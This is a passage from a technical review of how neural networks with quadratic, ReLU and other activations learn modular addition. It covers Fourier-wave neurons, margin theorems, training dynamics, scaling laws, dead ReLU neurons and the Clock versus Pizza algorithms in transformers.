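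*Grokking modular arithmetic* (Gromov, 2023) had earlier given explicit weights for a quadratic network without this defect. In that network the two numbers have separate input weights, with phases φ₁ and φ₂, and the output phase must equal φ₁ + φ₂. The doubled phase is the special case φ₁ = φ₂. With separate phases, the terms behind the false peaks shift with φ₁ − φ₂, so they average out with the rest of the noise. The false peaks therefore come from sharing the input weights rather than from squaring.

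Gromov also trained such networks, and in them φ₁ + φ₂ minus the output phase clustered around zero. They reached high accuracy with fewer neurons than his formula with random phases, because training had arranged the phases to cancel better than random ones do. When he put ReLU into the network with the formula's weights, it still reached 100% accuracy, but only at a greater width. This fits the series above, where the useful wave is a smaller share of a ReLU neuron's output, so the network needs more neurons to average out the rest.

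He and colleagues measured how much the vote depends on variety by building 128-neuron predictors with restricted frequencies or phases. The average loss was 1.64 with one frequency, 0.029 with four, and about 7 × 10⁻¹⁵ with all eleven. Keeping all the frequencies but confining the phases to the first fifth of the circle raised the loss to 4.82, which is worse than the 3.14 from giving each of the 23 answers the same probability.

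### Swapping the activation function

If the algorithm needs only the wave cos 2t, weights trained with ReLU should still work when ReLU is replaced by any function that produces that wave. The full results of He and colleagues' swap test fit this prediction.

| Activation function | Accuracy | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU (as trained) | 1.000 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Absolute value | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| z² | 1.000 | 0.000 |
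| z⁴ | 1.000 | 3.1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| z⁸ | 1.000 | 0.051 |
| e^z | 1.000 | 6.5 × 10⁻⁴ |
| log(1 + e^(2z)) | 1.000 | 1.2 × 10⁻³ |
| z | 0.041 | 4.246 |
| z³ | 0.036 | 3.891 |

The two functions that fail are the two odd ones. When phases are evenly spread, almost every neuron has a partner with the same frequency and a phase that differs by half a turn. The two neurons have opposite input weights, so their preactivations are z and −z. Their output phases are twice their input phases and so differ by a full turn, which makes their output weights identical. An odd function therefore gives them opposite activities and their contributions cancel, while an even function gives them equal activities and their contributions add up.

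Any function is the sum of an even part and an odd part, and only the even part matters in this network. The even part of ReLU is |z|/2, and e^z also has an even part, although e^z looks nothing like a square. Having an even part is not quite sufficient, because −z² has one but would turn the peaks into troughs.

The test went only from ReLU to other functions and, like any swap, gives no evidence about the training path.

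### Why each neuron has one frequency

Waves are not the only solution. In *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023) construct a quadratic network that gets every pair right with weights spread over many frequencies. Something in training must therefore favour the waves, and they attribute this to the margin. The margin for a pair is the correct answer's score minus the highest wrong score, and a network's margin is the smallest of these over all pairs, with the total size of the weights held fixed. By an earlier theorem, when the penalty on large weights is vanishingly small, the network with the lowest penalized loss also has the largest possible margin.

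Morwani and colleagues prove that in every maximum-margin quadratic network with at least 4(p − 1) neurons, each neuron has a single frequency and every frequency occurs at least once. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) restates the theorem with its condition that the two input phases add up to the output phase, which is also Gromov's condition. To prove the theorem, Morwani and colleagues look for a network and a weighting of the input pairs that are each optimal given the other. Because the task is symmetric, equal weights on all pairs work. The problem then reduces to finding the neuron with the largest average margin for its size, which is a pure wave.

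The theorem depends on measuring a network's size by the sum of the cubes of its neurons' sizes, whereas ordinary weight decay uses the sum of the squares. Doubling all of a quadratic neuron's weights multiplies its output by eight, because each term in the output is a product of two input weights and one output weight. The ordinary penalty rises only fourfold, so it favors a few large neurons over many small ones. A penalty on the cubes also rises eightfold, which removes this preference. For a ReLU neuron, doubling the weights multiplies the output by four, so the ordinary penalty is already neutral.

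That paper compares the quadratic network with a ReLU network only in a figure, but the resemblance is striking. For p = 71, neurons from a ReLU network trained with the ordinary penalty and from a quadratic network trained with the cubic penalty both show clean waves with one dominant frequency. The prediction that every frequency occurs held in He and colleagues' ReLU network, but Nanda and colleagues' transformer used only five of its 56 possible frequencies.

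### Frequencies compete within a neuron

A theorem about the best network doesn't show how training reaches it, but He and colleagues explain part of the process by following a quadratic network that starts from very small weights. At first its outputs are close to zero, so it gives all answers nearly the same probability. Lowering the loss then amounts to raising the average gap between the correct score and the mean score, which links their account to Morwani and colleagues' account. At this stage the neurons don't influence one another, and each frequency within a neuron grows independently of the others.

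Let α and β now be the heights of one frequency's input and output waves in a given neuron, and let D = 2φ − ψ be the mismatch between twice the input phase and the output phase ψ. Up to the choice of time unit, they follow

dα/dt = 2pαβ cos D

dβ/dt = pα² cos D

dD/dt = −p(4β + α²/β) sin D.

Under the last equation, the mismatch D shrinks towards zero. It can also rest at exactly D = 180°, but any deviation from that point grows. The waves align before they have grown much. If both start at the same height with a mismatch of 90°, the mismatch falls to about 4° by the time the output wave has doubled in height. The starting phases are random and spread evenly over the whole circle, so the final phases are too, now with ψ = 2φ.

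Once aligned, a frequency grows faster than exponentially, because the heights of its input and output waves each speed up the other's growth. Suppose two aligned frequencies in one neuron both have input waves √2 times as tall as their output waves, the ratio that growth tends towards, and one frequency starts 10% larger than the other. By the time the larger one has grown tenfold, the smaller has grown 5.5-fold. By the time the larger one has grown a hundredfold, the smaller has grown only tenfold, so the larger is now 11 times the size of the smaller. He and colleagues call this a lottery ticket mechanism, since the random starting weights decide the winner. They prove that if all frequencies start at the same height, the one with the smallest initial mismatch wins with high probability.

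The equations hold only while the outputs are small. Once the outputs grow, each neuron's contribution changes the error left for the others to reduce, and the equations omit this interaction.

*Alternating Gradient Flows* analyzes quadratic networks trained with squared-error loss during that later period. It divides the neurons into dormant ones, whose weights are still tiny, and active ones. Each dormant neuron's weights turn towards the direction that best matches the error left by the active neurons. The first dormant neuron to grow large becomes active, the active neurons readjust together, and the loss drops. For modular addition, the paper represents each number as a shifted copy of one fixed list and shows that the network learns the frequencies from strongest to weakest in that list. In an experiment with p = 20 and 18 neurons, the list contained frequencies 1, 3 and 5 with strengths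 10, 5 and 2.5, and the network learned them in that order. The theory also gives a minimum waiting time for each frequency, which, other things being equal, grows eightfold when the strength halves.

With the usual arbitrary labels, all frequencies are equally strong in the input, so this theory predicts no order among them. The random starting weights must therefore determine the order. The paper's main experiment on modular addition used squares throughout, so it gives no direct evidence about ReLU.

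When some pairs are missing from the training data, growth alone leaves a noisy wave. He and colleagues also trained their ReLU network on 75% of the pairs, with strong weight decay. The network first memorized the training pairs. It also got their mirrored pairs right, since it treats a + b and b + a identically, but it failed on pairs it had seen in neither order. At that point, one frequency already stood out in each neuron, mixed with noise from other frequencies. Weight decay then removed the noise, and accuracy on the unseen pairs rose.

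Wang and colleagues found a similar dependence on weight decay in networks with GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, after giving 10% of the training examples random labels. Without weight decay, the network memorized all the training examples and scored zero on new pairs. With a little, it still memorized the random labels but also got the new pairs right. With more, it stopped fitting the random labels and kept the rule, and with too much it failed to train. In their theory, weight decay acts as a threshold, which a frequency passes only if it grows fast enough from its starting weights.

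### What changes under ReLU

The competition theorem applies to quadratic networks. Under ReLU, different frequencies in a neuron interact, and He and colleagues prove a more limited result. They take a neuron whose input and output weights are both pure waves of frequency k and calculate the direction of the next training step. If the phases match, the part of the step at frequency k strengthens the existing waves without shifting them, as it does with squares. But the step also contains harmonics, which are waves at multiples of k. The part at frequency rk, relative to the part at k, shrinks in proportion to 1/r².

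The paper contradicts itself on which layer receives which harmonics. In its experiments, the input weights leak only into odd multiples of k (3k, 5k and so on), while the output weights leak into all multiples (2k, 3k and so on). Its proposition instead assigns the odd multiples to the output weights. The derivation in the appendix supports the experimental result. With matching phases, the push on the input weight for the number j is proportional to |sin v| cos v, where v = ωj + φ. This expression changes sign when v moves by half a turn, so it contains only odd harmonics. The push on the output weight for answer c follows |cos(ωc/2 + φ)|, the same function as in the ReLU derivation, which contains every harmonic of ω. The proposition therefore swaps the two layers, and the last lines of its proof have "even" where the formula has "odd".

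The formulas also show that the leakage can be substantial. In the output weights, the push at 2k is a fifth of the push at k. In the input weights, the pushes at 3k and 5k are three fifths and a seventh of the push at k. Even so, the harmonics stayed small in the experiment. After 30,000 steps, one neuron that started at frequency 1 had small values at frequencies 3 and 5 in its input weights and at 2 and 3 in its output weights. A single-step calculation cannot explain why they stayed small, and the counterexample paper showed that a lone ReLU neuron does not always settle on one frequency.

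Quadratic and ReLU neurons also differ in how their growth depends on their size. An aligned quadratic neuron's relative growth rate is proportional to its size, so the advantage that selects one frequency within a neuron also selects a few neurons within the network. A ReLU neuron's output is proportional to z instead of z², and it grows only exponentially at the start of training. Two aligned ReLU neurons of the same frequency therefore grow by the same factor, and the ratio of their sizes stays fixed.

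Squares make the theory tractable, but He and colleagues report that training with them is often unstable and leaves the neurons badly unbalanced, because the few with well-matched starting phases dominate the output while the rest hardly grow. This undermines the vote, which needs many neurons of similar height to cancel the noise. They suggest training methods that normalize the size of each step or of the weights. In their set-up, ReLU consistently gave the expected waves without such measures.

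Gromov had less trouble, training quadratic networks successfully by plain gradient descent without a weight penalty. His use of squared-error loss may have helped. That loss is lowest when outputs match their targets, while the loss in He and colleagues' experiments keeps falling as the gaps between the scores grow.

Wang and colleagues trained networks of 2,000 neurons from scratch with several activation functions, using p = 113. With z alone as the activation, the network could hardly fit the training data. With tanh, a smooth odd function, it did very poorly on new pairs. Squares and ReLU both generalized well with suitable weight decay. The even part therefore matters for learning the rule as well as for applying it. However, the networks had no bias terms. A bias could shift a tanh neuron to a range where its response is no longer odd, so the failure of tanh may be specific to this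 architecture.

Their theory explains the pattern by how the activation function behaves near zero, since small starting weights keep all the preactivations there. In that range, a smooth function is approximately c₁z + ½c₂z². In modular addition, one of the two numbers alone gives no information about the answer, so the effects of the linear term cancel from the leading part of the training equations and those of the squared term remain. GELU, for example, is close to z/2 + 0.4z² near zero, so early in training a GELU network should behave much like a quadratic one. Tanh has no squared term, so nothing is left to drive the waves.

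To test the approximation, Wang and colleagues trained a small GELU network with p = 7 and ran the simplified equations from the same starting weights. About half of the 50 neurons developed a dominant frequency, and the simplified equations predicted the right frequency for 93% of these. Guessing would have been right a third of the time, since only three frequencies are possible. The agreement is good, though the test is small.

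This explanation doesn't cover ReLU, which has a corner at zero that doesn't resemble a parabola at any scale. Wang and colleagues therefore rely on experiments to describe how ReLU networks train. In these experiments, the frequencies of a neuron's input and output weights came to match and their phases aligned, much as with GELU.

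## Where quadratic and ReLU networks differ

Networks with quadratic or ReLU activations can both add two numbers modulo p because the method needs only products of two waves. The choice of activation can matter a great deal for the many tasks that need more than this, and for questions about a network's neurons rather than its outputs.

### Products of more than two inputs

A two-layer quadratic network without bias terms computes

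f(x) = Σₕ vₕ(wₕ·x)² = xᵀMx, where M = Σₕ vₕwₕwₕᵀ.

The quadratic network's output is a quadratic form, xᵀMx, which is a weighted sum of the products xᵢxⱼ. Adding neurons allows more choices of the matrix M but never produces a product of three inputs.

The product x₁x₂ is a quadratic form, and two quadratic neurons compute it exactly as ¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)². Replacing the squares with absolute values and the quarters with halves gives ½|x₁ + x₂| − ½|x₁ − x₂|, which a bias-free ReLU network can use to solve XOR. This second formula returns the smaller of the two magnitudes with the sign of the product, so it matches the first whenever both inputs are 1 or −1. At (2, 2), however, the squares give 4 and the absolute values give 2. A researcher who tested only inputs of 1 and −1 could not tell the two networks apart from their outputs. The table for modular addition is just as limited, because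 its inputs are always zeros and ones, so perfect agreement there is no evidence that two networks agree on other inputs.

A quadratic network of any width cannot always add three numbers modulo p correctly. Each term in an answer's score depends on at most two of the numbers, say a₁ and a₂. With those two fixed, the correct answer takes each of the p possible values once as a₃ varies. Averaged over all inputs, the term is therefore the same for the correct answer as for all answers. This holds for every term, so the correct answer's average score equals the average score of all answers. A network that was always right would give the correct answer a higher average score. By the same argument, a network with a polynomial activation function needs degree at least k to add k numbers modulo p.

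*Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2024) studies networks that add k numbers using the k-th power as the activation function. It extends the margin theorem of Morwani and colleagues to this case. In the maximum-margin network, each neuron has a single frequency, its k input phases add up to its output phase, and every frequency occurs in some neuron. The wave mechanism therefore also applies when there are more numbers to add, provided that the activation's exponent equals the number of inputs.

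The theorem assumes at least 2^(2k−2)(p − 1) neurons, which is 4(p − 1) for two numbers and 64(p − 1) for four. Much of this growth comes from unwanted waves that other neurons have to cancel. A product of k cosines is a sum of 2^(k−1) waves, one for each way of adding or subtracting the angles, and only one of them depends on the sum of all k numbers. Li and colleagues note that their bound may not be tight.

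They tested the prediction with k = 4 and p = 47, using 2,944 neurons, the number in the theorem. They trained on half of the table's roughly 4.9 million entries. The neurons settled on clean single waves, with the frequencies spread almost evenly. Grokking, a long delay between fitting the training data and getting new examples right, weakened as k increased.

### What sine activations change

A sine activation makes modular addition much easier to compute because the sine function already repeats. In *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition*, Huang and Li (2025) prove that two sine neurons are enough to compute the modular sum of a list of any fixed length m, when the network receives a count of how often each number occurs in the list.

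To see how this can work, give the first neuron the weight 2πj/p for the number j. If the numbers add up to S, its preactivation is 2πS/p and its activity is sin(2πS/p), which depends only on the remainder of S. Give the second neuron the weight 2πj/p + π/(2m). The m small shifts add up to a quarter turn, so its activity is cos(2πS/p). With output weights sin(2πc/p) and cos(2πc/p), the score of answer c is

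sin(2πc/p) sin(2πS/p) + cos(2πc/p) cos(2πS/p) = cos(2π(S − c)/p),

which is highest when c is correct. The shift of π/(2m) works for one length only. A bias term of π/2 does the same job for every length, and Huang and Li prove that two neurons with bias terms can handle all lengths at once.

ReLU networks without bias terms need many more neurons here, at least (m − p)/(p + 2), or 40 for m = 1,000 numbers and p = 23. A rough argument for this starts with a list of zeros and changes them to ones, one at a time. The correct answer then cycles through 0 to p − 1 about m/p times. Each answer's score changes linearly along this path except where a neuron switches on or off. Within a linear stretch, an answer that no longer has the highest score cannot regain it, so each stretch covers at most one cycle. Each neuron switches only once along the path, so the network needs roughly m/p neurons.

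Such a network also cannot be right for both of two lengths that differ modulo p. For example, two ones add up to 2 and three ones add up to 3, but the two inputs lie on the same ray from the origin, so a bias-free ReLU network gives both the same answer. The missing bias terms cause this limit, and a bias-free quadratic network has it too.

In experiments with matched architectures, sine networks consistently generalized better than ReLU networks. On lists much longer than those in training, the sine networks stayed nearly perfectly accurate, while the ReLU networks fell to chance. Transformers with sine activations also needed fewer examples than those with ReLU or GELU. These advantages are large, but the task is periodic and the sine activation has that periodicity built in.

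### Learning the function without its neurons

If all the output weights of a quadratic network equal 1, then M = WᵀW, where the rows of W are the neurons' input weights. Multiplying W by a rotation R changes every neuron but leaves M alone, since (RW)ᵀ(RW) = WᵀRᵀRW = WᵀW. For example, neurons with weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) compute x₁² + x₂². After a 45-degree rotation, they compute

((x₁ + x₂)/√2)² + ((x₁ − x₂)/√2)²,

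which is still x₁² + x₂². With ReLU, the original pair outputs 1 at the point (1, 0) and the rotated pair outputs about 1.41. ReLU neurons can trade places without changing the output, but a rotation that mixes them generally does change it.

This matters in teacher-student experiments, where a teacher network with random weights labels random inputs and a student network learns from the labels. A quadratic student that finds M labels every new input correctly, even if none of its neurons resembles any of the teacher's. Quadratic networks that learn modular addition have less of this freedom, because each neuron has its own p output weights, so rotating the neurons generally changes the scores.

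Barbier, Camilli and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal generalisation and learning transition in extensive-width shallow neural networks near interpolation*, ask when students with other activation functions recover the neurons. Their inputs are Gaussian, the number of neurons is proportional to the number of inputs d, and the number of examples n is proportional to d², so n is comparable to the number of weights. The student is Bayesian, meaning that it averages over all possible weights in proportion to how well they explain the labels. No method could achieve a lower average error.

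With few examples, the student's neurons do not line up with the teacher's. Above a threshold number of examples, they line up one to one, which Barbier and colleagues call specialization. For ReLU with Gaussian weights, equal output weights, half as many neurons as inputs and label noise of variance 0.1, their approximate formula puts the threshold at n/d² ≈ 5.54, where n is the number of examples and d is the number of inputs. Their simulations used 150 inputs, which puts the threshold at about 125,000 examples, or 11 per hidden weight. A quadratic network with Gaussian weights has no such threshold, so its neurons do not line up with the teacher's however much data it gets.

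*Statistical mechanics of extensive-width Bayesian neural networks near interpolation* (Barbier, Camilli and colleagues, 2025) explains why. The rotations form a very large family, and Gaussian weights are equally probable before and after a rotation, so neither the labels nor the student's prior can single out the teacher's neurons. If the prior restricts every teacher weight to 1 or −1, most rotations violate that restriction, and specialization can occur even with a quadratic activation. Adding any other term to the activation function also breaks the symmetry.

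### How far the quadratic approximation goes

For Gaussian inputs, an activation function splits into uncorrelated constant, linear, quadratic and higher parts. With n proportional to d², the student learns the linear part of the teacher completely and the quadratic part gradually. The higher parts act like noise until the neurons align. *Statistical physics of deep learning* (Barbier, Camilli and colleagues, 2025) therefore describes a student below the threshold as learning the best quadratic approximation of its teacher.

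This approximation is very good for ReLU. If a neuron's preactivation is a standard Gaussian variable, the linear part accounts for 73% of the variance in its activity, the quadratic part for 23%, and everything else for about 3%. So a student can predict a ReLU teacher's outputs well without identifying its neurons. Tanh has no quadratic part, so a tanh student's error stays flat below the threshold and then drops suddenly.

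Unequal output weights make specialization gradual. A teacher neuron with a large output weight has more influence on the labels, so the student needs fewer examples to learn it. In a tanh network with two sizes of output weight, the neurons with the larger weights specialized first, and the others did so at n/d² ≈ 5. If the output weights vary continuously, the theory predicts a continuous series of such transitions.

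Training can fail to find the teacher's neurons even with enough data. Barbier and colleagues used Adam, a standard optimizer, to train students on teachers with equal output weights. The error fell quickly and then plateaued, and the number of updates needed to leave the plateau grew exponentially with d. For ReLU, the plateau was at twice the error of the best unspecialized predictor. Students with five times as many neurons as the teacher reached about 1.2 times that predictor's error, as if they averaged five separate solutions, but they did not specialize either. When the output weights were Gaussian, the researchers found no clear sign of such an obstacle.

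In this setting, quadratic theory applies to the outputs of ReLU networks when data or training time is limited, but not to their neurons once the student specializes. The analysis behind the thresholds covers only trained networks, and the evidence about the training path is experimental.

### Scaling laws from quadratic networks

A scaling law describes how the loss falls as a power of training time, data or network size. *Learning quadratic neural networks in high dimensions* (Ben Arous, Erdogdu and colleagues, 2025) proves such laws for quadratic networks with Gaussian inputs. The teacher is a sum of squares along perpendicular directions, where direction j has coefficient λⱼ = j^(−α).

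The student learns the directions one after another, and direction j takes a time proportional to 1/λⱼ, and so to j^α. After time t it has learned roughly t^(1/α) directions. Each unlearned direction j adds λⱼ² to the loss, and for α above ½ these terms sum to roughly t^(−(2α−1)/α). A student with r neurons can learn at most r directions, which leaves a further loss of about r^(−(2α−1)). With α = 1, doubling both the training time and the width halves the loss. Stochastic gradient descent, which uses a fresh example at each step, follows the same law, with the number of steps in place of time and an adjustment for the step size.

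The directions in this theory need not correspond to individual neurons. Rotating the student's neurons doesn't change its output, so Ben Arous and colleagues measure how much of each teacher direction lies in the space that the student's neurons span together. The teacher's directions are perpendicular partly because of how the teacher is described. Any quadratic teacher can be described by perpendicular directions, the eigenvectors of its matrix M, which M only stretches or shrinks.

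Suppose a teacher has two neurons of length 1 with equal output weights, at an angle of 45 degrees. One eigenvector lies halfway between them, with coefficient 1.71, and the other is perpendicular to it, with coefficient 0.29. If learning time is proportional to 1/λ, a quadratic student learns the first direction almost six times as fast as the second. But the two teacher neurons are equally strong, and neither points along an eigenvector.

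A ReLU teacher generally can't be rewritten in terms of eigenvectors in this way. If its neurons are already perpendicular, they coincide with the eigenvectors, and the quadratic law has a better chance of describing how a ReLU student learns them. *Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks* (2025) also assumes perpendicular teacher neurons, with output weights that follow a power law, and derives scaling laws in the student's width and the number of training steps. For other ReLU teachers, the quadratic law should at most describe the part of the loss that comes from the quadratic approximation. It would not describe a later drop in the loss when individual neurons specialize.

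The start of training differs too. A single quadratic neuron with random starting weights begins close to a resting point and spends a time proportional to log d on a plateau, whereas a ReLU student on Gaussian inputs can start learning immediately from the activation's linear part. The quadratic exponents are therefore hypotheses to test in ReLU networks, especially since Ben Arous and colleagues assume that the teacher's width grows more slowly than d, while the specialization results are for the case where the two grow together.

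### Neurons that switch off

ReLU is flat for negative preactivations, so a neuron that is inactive on every input stops learning and is called dead. In *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition*, Memana uses this to prove that, for every prime p ≥ 5, a single ReLU neuron can with positive probability stop learning without settling on one frequency.

The neuron has separate input weights u and v for the two numbers. At the start, u(0) and v(0) are positive and the other input weights are negative enough that the neuron responds only to the pair (0, 0). Its output weight for the correct answer, 0, is lower than all its other output weights by a gap g. The neuron's activity s therefore makes the correct answer less likely, and training reduces both s and g. While this happens, the quantity

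g² − ps²/(2(p − 1))

stays constant. If it starts above zero, g can't reach zero while the neuron is active, but s reaches zero in a finite time. For example, if p = 5 and both s and g start at 1, the gap is still 0.61 when the activity runs out. The neuron is then inactive on all 25 pairs, and its weights freeze.

The frozen input weights are zero for the number 0 and the same negative value for every other number. Apart from a constant, this pattern is a single spike, which contains every frequency equally. The output weights have the same shape, but inverted. Each of the (p − 1)/2 frequencies therefore has 2/(p − 1) of the energy, which is the sum of the squared weights after subtracting their averages. For p = 23 this is 9%, whereas a pure wave would have all its energy at one frequency.

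Nearby starting weights lead to a similar result, so the probability is positive for Gaussian starting weights, though it may be very small. The chance that such a neuron starts active on exactly one pair is at most p²/2^p, which is less than one in 10,000 for p = 23. Other starting points may also fail, but the theorem gives no estimate of how many.

An appendix, which the language model GPT-5.6 Sol drafted and Memana edited, extends the result. With ordinary gradient descent, the neuron can die after a single step. In another case, it stays active and memorizes one table entry while its weights grow without limit, and its energy is again spread evenly over the frequencies. Smooth activation functions that are exactly zero for negative inputs can fail in the same way. It remains open whether this can happen with softplus, log(1 + e^z), a smooth relative of ReLU whose slope is positive everywhere.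 The quadratic activation also has no flat region, so a quadratic neuron can lose its gradient on every pair only if all its preactivations are exactly zero or the errors it responds to cancel.

Wide networks may escape the problem because they do not depend on any one neuron. A dead neuron adds nothing to the scores, so the others can still carry out the vote. If a neuron begins to memorize one pair, other neurons can learn to answer that pair correctly, which leaves little error to drive the spike's growth. Weight decay would shrink a dead neuron's weights towards zero but would not revive it, because shrinking them all by the same factor leaves every preactivation negative. The margin theorem of Morwani and colleagues applies only to wide networks, so it does not cover a lone neuron. Every neuron in He and colleagues' ReLU network had a clean wave, so failures of this kind can't be common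 in a network like theirs.

### Which functions a network favours

Two activation functions can allow a network to express the same functions but make different ones likely. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2024) drew weights at random, evaluated the untrained networks on a grid of inputs, and measured how rapidly the outputs varied across it. ReLU networks almost always computed slowly varying functions, regardless of depth or weight size. With tanh, Gaussian or sine activations, larger weights and more layers made the functions much more complex. Gating, in which one set of activities multiplies another, raised the complexity, while layer normalization and residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, lowered it. The complexity of an untrained network also correlated strongly with that of the same architecture after training.

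Frequency in these measurements refers to variation across a continuous input, whereas a neuron's frequency in modular addition describes a pattern across arbitrary labels. The comparison also leaves out quadratic activations, though part of their behavior follows from algebra. A two-layer quadratic network computes a polynomial of degree two, however large its weights are. Each further quadratic layer doubles the degree, so three hidden layers reach degree eight. Depth should therefore affect the complexity of a quadratic network more than that of a ReLU network.

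A preference for simple functions helps only if the target is simple. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) used an outer training loop to learn an activation function for each dataset. On image classification, the learned functions improved little on ReLU, and training that started from ReLU arrived at a curve close to GELU. When the same networks output the class as a number, irregular activation functions did clearly better. On 16 tabular datasets, learned activation functions closed the gap between standard networks and decision trees.

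On algorithmic tasks where ReLU networks grok, a learned activation function could eliminate the delay before generalization. Teney and colleagues take this as evidence that grokking comes from a mismatch between the architecture and the data. If they are right, the time a quadratic network takes to generalize is weak evidence of how long a ReLU network will take, even if both end up with the same algorithm.

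## Constant attention and trained attention in modular addition

Results about two-layer networks apply to a one-layer transformer only if its attention layer does little more than add up the inputs. Constant attention guarantees this, but trained attention can do more because its weights depend on the input numbers. In 2023, Zhong and colleagues argued that this difference leads to different algorithms for modular addition: a transformer with trained attention multiplies the embeddings of the two numbers, while one with constant attention averages them. In two 2025 papers that share most of their authors, researchers replied that both transformers work in the same way.

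A short calculation shows where a multiplication could come from. With two positions, softmax attention gives the first number a weight of ½ + ε and the second a weight of ½ − ε, where ε depends on both numbers and lies between −½ and ½. If V_a and V_b are their value vectors, an attention head outputs

½(V_a + V_b) + ε(V_a − V_b).

The first term is the plain average, which is all that constant attention computes. (Zhong and colleagues set the attention weights to 1, which only doubles the average.) The second term multiplies ε, which is a function of the inputs, by another function of the inputs, so it can supply products such as cos(ωa) cos(ωb) before the MLP. Much of the dispute is about how large the second term is in trained networks.

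### Clock and Pizza

Both algorithms first place each number a on a circle, at the point E_a = (cos ωa, sin ωa), where ω is again 2πk/p.

The Clock algorithm adds the angles of the two points. Nanda and colleagues had described it in a transformer with trained attention, and Zhong and colleagues gave it its name. It multiplies the coordinates of the two embeddings and combines the products:

cos(ω(a + b)) = cos ωa cos ωb − sin ωa sin ωb

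sin(ω(a + b)) = cos ωa sin ωb + sin ωa cos ωb.

These are the coordinates of a new point on the same circle, at the sum of the two angles. The output layer takes the dot product of this point with the point for each candidate answer c, so the score of c is

Clock(c) = cos(ω(a + b − c)).

The Pizza algorithm instead averages the two embeddings, which gives a point inside the circle:

½(E_a + E_b) = cos(ω(a − b)/2) · (cos(ω(a + b)/2), sin(ω(a + b)/2)).

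For a given answer, the midpoints of all the pairs with that answer lie on one line through the centre. The lines for different answers divide the disc into thin slices, and the network has to find the slice that contains the midpoint. The direction of the midpoint gives only half the angle of the answer, so the MLP has to double it, as in the two-layer ReLU network for the same task. Zhong and colleagues illustrate this step with the approximation |cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t, which needs absolute values but no multiplication. The score is

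Pizza(c) = |cos(ω(a − b)/2)| cos(ω(a + b − c)).

The two formulas differ only in the factor that depends on a − b. On an ordinary clock face, with p = 12 and k = 1, the midpoint of 3 and 5 lies at an angle of 120 degrees, 0.87 of the radius from the centre. Doubling the angle gives 240 degrees, the position of 8. The pair 10 and 10 also adds to 8 modulo 12. Its midpoint lies at 300 degrees, directly across the centre from the first midpoint, and doubling that angle also gives 240 degrees.

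The pair 1 and 7 also adds up to 8, but these numbers are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre of the circle. The pairs 2 and 8, whose answer is 10, and 3 and 9, whose answer is 0, have the same midpoint. Averaging makes these three pairs indistinguishable, and the Pizza formula gives every candidate answer a score of zero. The Clock products for 1 and 7 give −0.75 + 0.25 = −0.5 for the cosine and −0.43 − 0.43 = −0.87 for the sine, which is the position of 8.

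When p is odd, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but with p = 59 the factor can still fall to 0.027. Different frequencies compensate for one another's weak pairs, as they do in a two-layer network. The constant-attention network that Zhong and colleagues studied had three main circles, with frequencies 17, 3 and 44.

### Evidence from two trained networks

Zhong and colleagues trained both kinds of transformer on 80% of the pairs for p = 59. The two networks had the same architecture apart from attention, with embeddings of 128 numbers, four attention heads and 512 hidden neurons in the MLP. Both learned circular embeddings.

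The researchers first measured gradient symmetry. For a given answer, they calculated how its score would respond to small changes in each of the two embeddings and took the cosine similarity of the two gradients. If a score depends only on the sum of the embeddings, as in Pizza, the gradients are identical. In the Clock formula, the gradients point in the directions ω(c − b) and ω(c − a), so their similarity is cos(ω(a − b)), which averages to zero over all pairs. Gradient symmetry was 99.37% in the constant-attention network and 33.36% in the trained-attention network.

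The high score is weak evidence of what the network learned, because constant attention almost guarantees it. With constant attention, only the skip connection, which carries the second number's embedding past the attention layer, treats the two numbers differently. The low score shows that the network with trained attention was not just adding the embeddings. But the score is well above zero, so that network was probably not a pure Clock either.

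Their other measure is distance irrelevance. For each value of a − b, they took the standard deviation of the correct answer's score over all pairs with that difference. They then averaged these standard deviations and divided by the standard deviation over all pairs. The result is near 0 if the score depends only on the difference between the numbers, and near 1 if the difference hardly matters. It was 0.17 for constant attention and 0.85 for trained attention, which is consistent with the two formulas.

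For the constant-attention network only, they also reduced the embeddings to a single circle and tested both formulas. The Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the scores, and the Clock formula explained about 75%. That 75% is weak support for Clock, since its formula would explain about 80% of the variance even in a network that followed Pizza exactly.

With only one circle left, the constant-attention network was right on 32.8% of pairs, and its accuracy fell to zero at particular values of a − b. The trained-attention network's accuracy did not depend on a − b, but its scores varied with a + b, which the Clock formula doesn't predict. Zhong and colleagues conjecture that the last step, the comparison with each answer, is imprecise when only one circle remains.

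The constant-attention network had also developed a partial remedy for opposite points. Each main circle came with an accompanying circle of twice its frequency, on which numbers that are nearly opposite on the main circle lie close together. Averaging on this second circle, with a minus sign in the output weights, gives

−cos(ω(a − b)) cos(ω(a + b − c)).

This needs no angle-doubling, because the midpoint already has the full angle. For opposite pairs the first factor is 1, so the accompanying circle supports the right answer where the main circle gives no signal. For equal numbers the first factor is −1, so the accompanying circle works against the right answer, but the main circle is strongest there. The accompanying circles mattered more early in training. In a similar network after 600 passes through the data, removing one lowered accuracy from 99.7% to 97.9%. In the finished network,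 removing all three lowered it only from 100% to 99.7%.

Zhong and colleagues studied the angle-doubling most closely in a network without attention. For one of its circles, 44 hidden neurons performed the doubling, and their combined output closely followed the wave 8 cos(2t + 2), where t is the half-angle ω(a + b)/2. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that, for the transformers, Zhong and colleagues confirmed the doubling by running the MLP on every possible input, without explaining how the MLP does it.

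### Changing the attention rate

To find out when each algorithm appears, Zhong and colleagues trained transformers with a mixture of the two kinds of attention. At an attention rate of α, each attention weight equals 1 − α plus α times its usual softmax value, so attention is constant at a rate of 0 and standard at a rate of 1.

Models of width 128 learned Pizza at low attention rates and Clock at high ones, with a fairly sharp changeover. The changeover came at a higher rate in wider models. The researchers suggest that extra width strengthens the linear layers more than attention, because an attention weight is a single number whatever the model's width. The pattern was similar with GELU, separate embeddings for the two numbers, and an equals sign at the end of the input.

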